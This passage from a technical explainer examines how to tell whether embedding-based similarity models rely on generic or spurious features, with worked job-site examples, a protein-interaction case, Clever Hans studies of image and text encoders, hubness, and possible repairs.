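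Sharing a licence doesn't make two jobs alike in other ways. A school nurse and an intensive-care nurse both need to be registered, but most of their daily work is different. The licence is decisive because nobody could move between the two jobs without it.

### The MAPK cascade

The SEEK paper contains an unusually good test of whether specific reasons deserve more trust. Sousa and colleagues begin with two proteins, protransforming growth factor α (TGF-α) and disks large homolog 2 (Dlg2). They argue that an explanation of why the proteins interact would gain trust if it mentioned that both take part in the "MAPK cascade", a set of signalling pathways in the cell, but that mentioning that both occur in the "plasma membrane" would add nothing because the term is so general.

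The same pair appears later among four examples of SEEK's predictions. SEEK predicts an interaction, and its explanation highlights the MAPK cascade and a part of the plasma membrane, but the dataset labels the pair as not interacting. If the label is right, the explanation's specificity would have increased trust in a wrong prediction.

Sousa and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong. Their negative examples are 23,571 random pairs, so "not interacting" means only that no one has recorded an interaction. They also cite evidence that the protein Dlg5 regulates TGF-β and that both activate the MAPK cascade. They describe these proteins as highly similar to the original two.

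The analogy is weaker than it sounds because TGF-α and TGF-β, despite their names, belong to different protein families and act through different receptors. The shared phrase "transforming growth factor" is a misleading overlap, as "analyst" can be in two job titles.

A rough calculation suggests that when SEEK predicts an interaction the dataset doesn't record, SEEK is more likely to be wrong than right, unless there is other evidence. The dataset has 6,738 proteins, which form about 22.7 million pairs, and about 0.1% of these are known interactions. Suppose ten times as many are unrecorded. About 1% of the random negatives, or some 240 pairs, would then really interact, and SEEK might detect 90% of them. If SEEK accepts about 8% of all the random negatives, as its precision and recall suggest, there are roughly 1,900 apparent false positives, and about one in nine of them would be a real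 interaction. This is still well above the 1% for a random negative.

The shared class means that both proteins have recorded roles in the same kind of signalling, which is less likely to happen by chance than both being in the membrane. This makes it reasonable to test the pair in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that they interact, because many proteins take part in the MAPK cascade without directly interacting with one another.

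### Separate scores for common and specialised skills

Designers can also avoid choosing a single weight for every kind of skill. The dataset from Howell and colleagues contains 29,256 skill names in three categories: specialised skills such as machine learning, software such as AutoCAD, and common skills such as customer service. For each pair of employer types in the same county, such as universities and private companies, it includes a separate similarity for each category of skills they ask for and one for all skills together.

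The categories depend on the kind of skill, so a rarely mentioned soft skill still counts as common, and SQL wouldn't become a common skill just because a county had many data jobs. Separate similarity figures for common and specialised skills also make some changes easier to interpret. For instance, the average cosine similarity between universities and companies rose from 0.30 in 2010 to 0.42 in 2024. If both had simply started to mention more soft skills, only the similarity for common skills should have risen.

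A job site could use the same approach to compare individual jobs, which the dataset doesn't do. If spreadsheets, SQL and the two analysts' three unshared skills count as specialised, the jobs share two of five specialised skills, a Jaccard similarity of 0.4. They also share the one remaining skill, which counts as common, so their similarity on common skills is 1. The earlier combined figure of 0.5 doesn't show this difference.

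Howell and colleagues recommend at least 100 postings for each employer type, because small samples make the similarities unreliable. A single advertisement is a much smaller sample, so a site should probably compare occupations first and treat individual advertisements with more caution.

### Checks against chance and purpose

A designer can check whether a pair's overlap is unusual by comparing it with the overlap of random pairs that have the same numbers of links. IDF corrects for the popularity of the shared entities, but not for how many entities each item links to. Himmelstein, Zietz and colleagues (2023) correct for both in *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights into how biomedical entities are related*.

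One program searches Hetionet, a biomedical graph with over 2 million edges, for paths between two nodes, such as Alzheimer's disease and the circadian rhythm. It counts the paths of each type, giving less weight to those through well-connected nodes. It then compares this weighted count with counts from shuffled graphs, using only pairs of nodes with the same numbers of links as the original two. The P value is the probability of getting a count at least this high by chance.

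The program also scores individual paths by multiplying each path's share of the weighted count by −log₁₀ P. A path that supplies 20% of the count scores 0.6 when P is 0.001, but only 0.06 when P is 0.5. If a job site scored shared skills this way, even the top skill would score low when the overall overlap was unremarkable.

The P values then need correcting for the number of chances to find a match. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each P value by the number of tests. In the catalogue with 2,000 rare skills, the chance of sharing any particular one is 0.0001, which looks highly significant. Multiplying it by 2,000 gives 0.2, close to the 0.18 chance of sharing at least one.

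A site that searches the whole catalogue for matches also has to allow for the number of pairs it compares. Each job would share two or more rare skills with about 17 of the other 999 by chance. *A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) recommends either the Bonferroni correction or a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected proportion of false matches among those accepted. The false discovery rate correction is less strict and may suit a site whose users will look at each match anyway.

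Neither correction accounts for bundles of skills. Shuffling the links breaks the bundles up, so a pair that shares one bundle of ten skills can look far more unusual than it is. Designers should merge the skills in each bundle, and any duplicate labels, before the test. They should also check rare links against the original advertisements.

An overlap that passes these tests is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be irrelevant to the person reading the list. Reviewers who know the jobs can judge its relevance without seeing the weights. For a career move, they could ask, for each shared skill, whether they would still consider an applicant who lacked it. In the hospital example, they would reject an applicant without nurse registration, but one who had never used the charting program would probably just need a day of training.

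## Can the lists show that a model relies on generic features?

An engineer who suspects that a job site's model gives high scores for trivial reasons can quickly check by reading the lists of shared skills for the highest-scoring pairs. If the lists contain little besides communication and spreadsheets, the model is probably relying on generic skills. The job-title study described earlier used its lists in much the same way.

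The usual ranking by IDF weight makes this check unreliable. For the two analysts, SQL has 72% of the IDF weight but supplies only 1 of the 8 points in the dot product. Communication and spreadsheets supply the other 7. If the site shows only the top skill, the engineer will see SQL and conclude that the model relies on a specific skill. The more heavily a ranking discounts common skills, the more it hides a model's reliance on them. A ranking that favors common skills makes every model appear to rely on generic features.

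### What an unweighted list can establish

An unweighted list of all shared skills includes the generic ones, but generic skills will appear often whatever the model does. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (2023) links oral comprehension to 682 occupations and near vision to 703, and it links each of its 31 general skills to about 564 occupations on average. In *Megatrend and Intervention Impact Analyser for Jobs*, the full matrix of occupation pairs was very large because it included pairs connected only loosely, by a very generic skill.

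Suppose a model correctly ignores communication and gives high scores only to pairs that share a rare skill. If skills are independent, about 64% of these pairs would also share communication. Because the rare skills differ from pair to pair, communication would probably be the most frequent entry in the lists, even though it never affected a score.

An unweighted list can give reason to suspect that a model relies on generic features, but it can't confirm this. The suspicion is stronger when a high-scoring pair shares no specific skill, though the graph may lack the edge that would explain the score.

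### A sounder procedure

To find out what the model relies on, the engineer needs the model as well as the graph:

1. Take a sample of high-scoring pairs and a sample of random pairs.
2. Estimate from the model how much each entity contributes to each score. Keep a separate entry for the part of the score that no entity accounts for.
3. Plot each entity's average contribution against the share of items that have it, once for each sample.
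4. Delete the entities that stand out, as a group, and check whether the high scores survive.

The toy catalogue shows why the random pairs matter. For simplicity, suppose that jobs acquire the three skills independently, no other skills affect the dot product, and a score of 7 or more counts as high. A pair can reach 7 only by sharing both communication and spreadsheets, which 16% of pairs do.

| Skill | Share of jobs | IDF weight for the analysts | Points in the analysts' dot product | Average points, random pairs | Average points, high-scoring pairs |
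|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 80% | 7% | 4 | 2.56 | 4 |
| Spreadsheets | 50% | 22% | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| SQL | 10% | 72% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Communication contributes the most to the high-scoring pairs, but it also adds a lot to random ones. If all 1,000 jobs required it, it would add 4 to every dot product and wouldn't change the ranking. Spreadsheets account for 2.25 of the 3.69 points that separate the high-scoring pairs from the random ones, and communication accounts for the other 1.44. SQL contributes no more to high-scoring pairs than to others, so this model does rank jobs by generic skills.

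Removal confirms it. Without communication and spreadsheets, the analysts' cosine falls from 0.73 to 0.26, whereas without SQL it is still 0.70.

Even then, the engineer has shown only that the model relies on common skills, and that reliance may be appropriate, as with nurse registration in the earlier hospital example. To see whether it does harm, she can test the model on cases where those skills no longer help it reach the right answer.

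### Logos and people in images

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) carried out both parts of such an investigation for images in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Clever Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintentional cues from its handler, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts.

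Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, the attribution method for pairs described earlier, to explain similarities between chest X-rays in a model called PubMedCLIP. For two pairs of images from COVID-19 patients, the similarity came from text printed on both images. A classifier built on the same embeddings was right 88.6% of the time, averaged over the two classes. This figure concealed a large difference between the two sources of images. The classifier was right about every image from the older hospital collection, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy cases from the newer, more varied one. (The test set had only 25 of those, so this is about ten images.)

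They then tested three general image models and a supervised baseline on photographs of trucks and fish, using both the original test images and images chosen or altered so that the suspect feature no longer helped. For trucks, they put a logo on every image. For fish, they kept only images with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table shows classification accuracy in percent on both sets of images.

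| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The accuracies fit the explanations fairly well. BiLRP had shown that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins used the trucks themselves. Only CLIP lost much accuracy when every truck had a logo. On the fish images, all three models had focused on the people. Some of the accuracy loss on those images may only mean that they are harder, since the supervised model also lost 2 points, but BarlowTwins lost 7.5.

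A graph would list "garbage truck" as the entity shared by both photographs, no matter which model compared them. The list would be correct for SimCLR and BarlowTwins but would hide CLIP's mistake.

### Nouns and names in text

Text encoders also rely on shortcuts. In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) generated 256 short sentences, such as "The cat quickly vanishes.", from every combination of a few words. They measured how much each shared element raised the cosine between two sentences. In MPNet, a widely used encoder, a shared subject raised it by 2.26 standard deviations, a shared verb by 0.74, a shared adverb by 0.33 and a shared final punctuation mark by 0.24.

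Word order mattered little. In sentences with a subject and an object, sharing both nouns raised the cosine by 2.98 standard deviations when the nouns kept their positions and by 2.85 when they swapped. An advertisement for someone who audits accountants could therefore have an embedding similar to that of one for someone whom accountants audit. The test sentences use a small vocabulary, so the effect sizes may partly depend on the choice of nouns and verbs, but the pattern held when the researchers repeated the tests with other words.

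Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested models newer than MPNet, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Each test has an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom.

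Names can have a similar effect. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares three short stories. In the first, Alejandro feeds an injured bird. The second describes Jelani doing the same thing, but in different words. In the third, Alejandro hunts the bird for food. Of 19 embedding models, 18 placed the first story closer to the third than to the second. The shared name is one possible reason, but the third story also repeats "the injured bird" and "food" from the first.

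Their larger test isolates names better. They made 20 versions of each film summary, changing only the names of people and countries, and compared the versions with each other. The average cosine ranged from 0.681 to 0.950, depending on the model. But a high average doesn't show that a model ignores names. GTE-base had the highest average, and it also gave 0.973 to the stories about feeding the bird and hunting it.

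"Alejandro" is a rare word, so these models don't rely only on generic features. A plot of contribution against frequency would place such a name among the specific entities, where it would look harmless. If the graph has no node for the name, its effect goes into the entry for everything else. The engineer should therefore look at the words behind any large contribution, including one from that entry.

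### Well-connected nodes and influential nodes

An engineer without access to the model might use centrality as a substitute, assuming that the best-connected skills influenced the embeddings most. Park and Neville (2023) explain in *Generating Post-hoc Explanations for Skip-gram-based Node Embeddings* why this can fail for DeepWalk and similar random-walk methods.

One way to measure a node's influence is to rewire its edges, learn the embeddings again and record how much the distances between nodes change. In one illustration, rewiring the node with the most edges moves its own cluster but leaves the other clusters in the same relative positions, while rewiring a node that connects several clusters changes the whole arrangement. It has been proved that the most influential node by this measure is the one with the most edges to other clusters.

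This result follows partly from the test's design, because the rewiring in the proof removes only edges between clusters. It also doesn't show that common skills lack influence, since communication probably has the most edges in a job graph, both overall and between clusters. The study does show that a high degree alone is not evidence of influence, but its measure concerns the whole set of embeddings, not the score of one pair.

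### Hubs

A pair can score high mainly because one of its items is close to almost everything. Such an item is called a hub, and the tendency of embeddings to produce hubs is called hubness. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measures hubness by counting how often each item appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, since every item has k neighbours. In high-dimensional embeddings, a few items can appear far more often than that, while many others, called antihubs, never appear.

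A vague advertisement could become a hub in the toy catalogue. Suppose a job requires only communication and spreadsheets. Its squared length is 7, and so is its dot product with either analyst's job, which gives cosines of

- 7 / √(7 × 12) ≈ 0.76 with the hospital data analyst
- 7 / √(7 × 10) ≈ 0.84 with the fraud analyst

Both scores are higher than the 0.73 between the two analysts. The vague job has no specialised skills to lower its score, so it is fairly close to most of the 400 or so jobs that require both generic skills. A shared-entity list is useful here because no specific skill would appear at the top, even if the list were ranked by IDF.

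Salvy and colleagues explain the general mechanism using random points from a bell-shaped distribution. In many dimensions, the directions from the centre to any two points are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between the points is about the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore closer to all the other points. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no centre of this kind, so they produce no hubs. Scaling real embeddings to length 1, as cosine similarity does, doesn't remove the problem because they are not spread evenly.

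Generic skills may contribute to hubness. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) mapped the 500 skills mentioned most often in job postings and found general skills towards the middle and specialised ones towards the edges. We would expect this layout if jobs with mostly general skills were hubs, but a two-dimensional map can't prove that they are.

Recent work on search reports the same pattern. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that hubs become more dominant as the number of dimensions grows and may appear in the results of many unrelated queries. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) argues that popular topics can push niche ones out of the results even when the training data are balanced. On a job site, this could keep an unusual occupation from appearing in anyone's recommendations.

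Some hubs are legitimate. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) finds that the hubs in language models' predictions are frequent words that suit the context, and notes that researchers have rarely asked whether hubs are always harmful. An office administrator's job may really resemble many others. The engineer can look for hubs by counting how often each job appears in other jobs' top ten, then check whether the most frequent ones do resemble the jobs whose lists they appear in.

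### Features learned from job advertisements

A skill graph can't show that a model uses information the graph doesn't record, such as what a skill is for. A sparse autoencoder might be able to show this. It is a network that represents a language model's internal state as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. People or other models then name each feature based on the text that activates it.

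In *Beyond Job Titles*, Cao, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied one with 65,536 features to the language model Llama 3.1 8B as it read job advertisements from a collection of 36,081, nearly all for internships. They point out that counting mentions of "Python" doesn't show whether the applicant will develop machine learning models or automate a business report.

The features do show some of this. A feature they call "developing machine learning models" was active in the task descriptions of 79.2% of the data scientist advertisements they selected, and "analysis and reporting" was active in those of 85.0% of the business analyst advertisements. To check such differences, they had a language model read advertisements from companies they had set aside. Using a definition they had based on the features, it found work on developing machine learning models in 48 of 98 data scientist advertisements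 and 5 of 98 data analyst advertisements.

Features also respond to things unrelated to the job. In a second analysis, which used an autoencoder for the model Gemma 2, clusters of task descriptions mostly separated advertisements from before and after January 2026. Advertisements from the two periods also differed in format and length, and the typical description was 39 tokens long in one analytics cluster and 160 in another. This is a nuisance for someone studying jobs, but it could help the engineer. If two advertisements scored high because both were short bulleted lists, a skill graph would have no node for that format, but a feature might respond to it.

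However, the study doesn't explain any similarity score, because the features come from Llama and Gemma, while the embeddings that Cao and colleagues compared come from separate encoders. To diagnose a job site's model, the engineer would need an autoencoder trained on that model's embeddings. She could then write each embedding as a sum of feature vectors plus a remainder, and the dot product would become a double sum over features, like the earlier one over skills. She would still need to check the feature names, since in one example the "spreadsheet and reporting skills" feature was active on the word "and".

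Having a language model read the job advertisements may be enough to find out what distinguishes two groups of jobs. Generating hypotheses this way cost $0.31, compared with $17.50 using the autoencoder's features. A third method, based on clusters of embeddings, cost $0.28 and found the same contrast between data scientists and data analysts. Neither of the cheaper methods shows which features a similarity model uses, though.

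### Repairs

If the procedure shows that a model relies harmfully on common features, the most thorough fix is to change how it is trained. Saeed and colleagues report that guiding random walks by their specificity measure, instead of by PageRank or frequency, produces embeddings that compare well with existing methods in recommendation, classification and regression. *More is not Always Better* (2020), an independent study, summarises their finding more cautiously, saying that restricting the graph to the relations that matter for one type of item, such as films, can outperform ordinary random walks.

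Training can also target hubs directly, as *NeighborRetr* (2025) does for a model that matches items across media such as text and images. It reduced the number of items that appear in fewer than four neighbour lists from 937 with CLIP to 121.

An easier fix is to remove the unwanted feature from a trained model or from its input. Kauffmann and colleagues deleted the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original images. Manchanda and Shivaswamy deleted names from texts before embedding them and reported significant gains on three tasks. They warn against doing this when the name matters, as in an article about Albert Einstein. Similarly, removing the direction that most jobs share in a hospital group's catalogue could remove information about nurse registration.

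More general corrections have had mixed results. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) standardised the values in text embeddings and then rescaled the distances between them, which reduced hubness and classification errors on three datasets. In *Contrastive Object Detection Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2021), standardisation made training harder and the results worse. For matching across media, *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that rescaling similarities works better than recentring embeddings.

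One popular form of rescaling, which *A Benchmarking Study of Embedding-based Entity Alignment for Knowledge Graphs* (2020) uses to match entities between graphs, is called CSLS:

CSLS(A, B) = 2 × cos(A, B) − r(A) − r(B)

Here r is an item's average cosine with its nearest neighbours, so hubs' scores drop the most. Suppose r is 0.75 for each analyst and 0.85 for the vague job. For the hospital data analyst, the fraud analyst now ranks above the vague job, at −0.04 against −0.07. For the fraud analyst, the vague job still comes first, at 0.07. An explanation of the adjusted score would also have to cover r, which depends on jobs outside the pair.

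The last option is to keep the embeddings for a first search and have another model rerank the results by reading both texts together. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) supports this with tests on sentence pairs whose word overlap doesn't reveal whether their meanings match. Models that read both sentences together were better at recognising when the meanings matched than classifiers that used separate embeddings, even with 49,000 pairs to train the classifiers. A small model trained to imitate the joint reading also improved a question-answering search based on cosine. The tests cover only this kind of paraphrase, and two good job matches are seldom paraphrases of each other.

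Reranking also can't recover a job that the first search didn't return. In the entity alignment benchmark, a large proportion of entities were never the nearest neighbour of any other entity. A longer first list would include some of them, but the second model would have to read more pairs.
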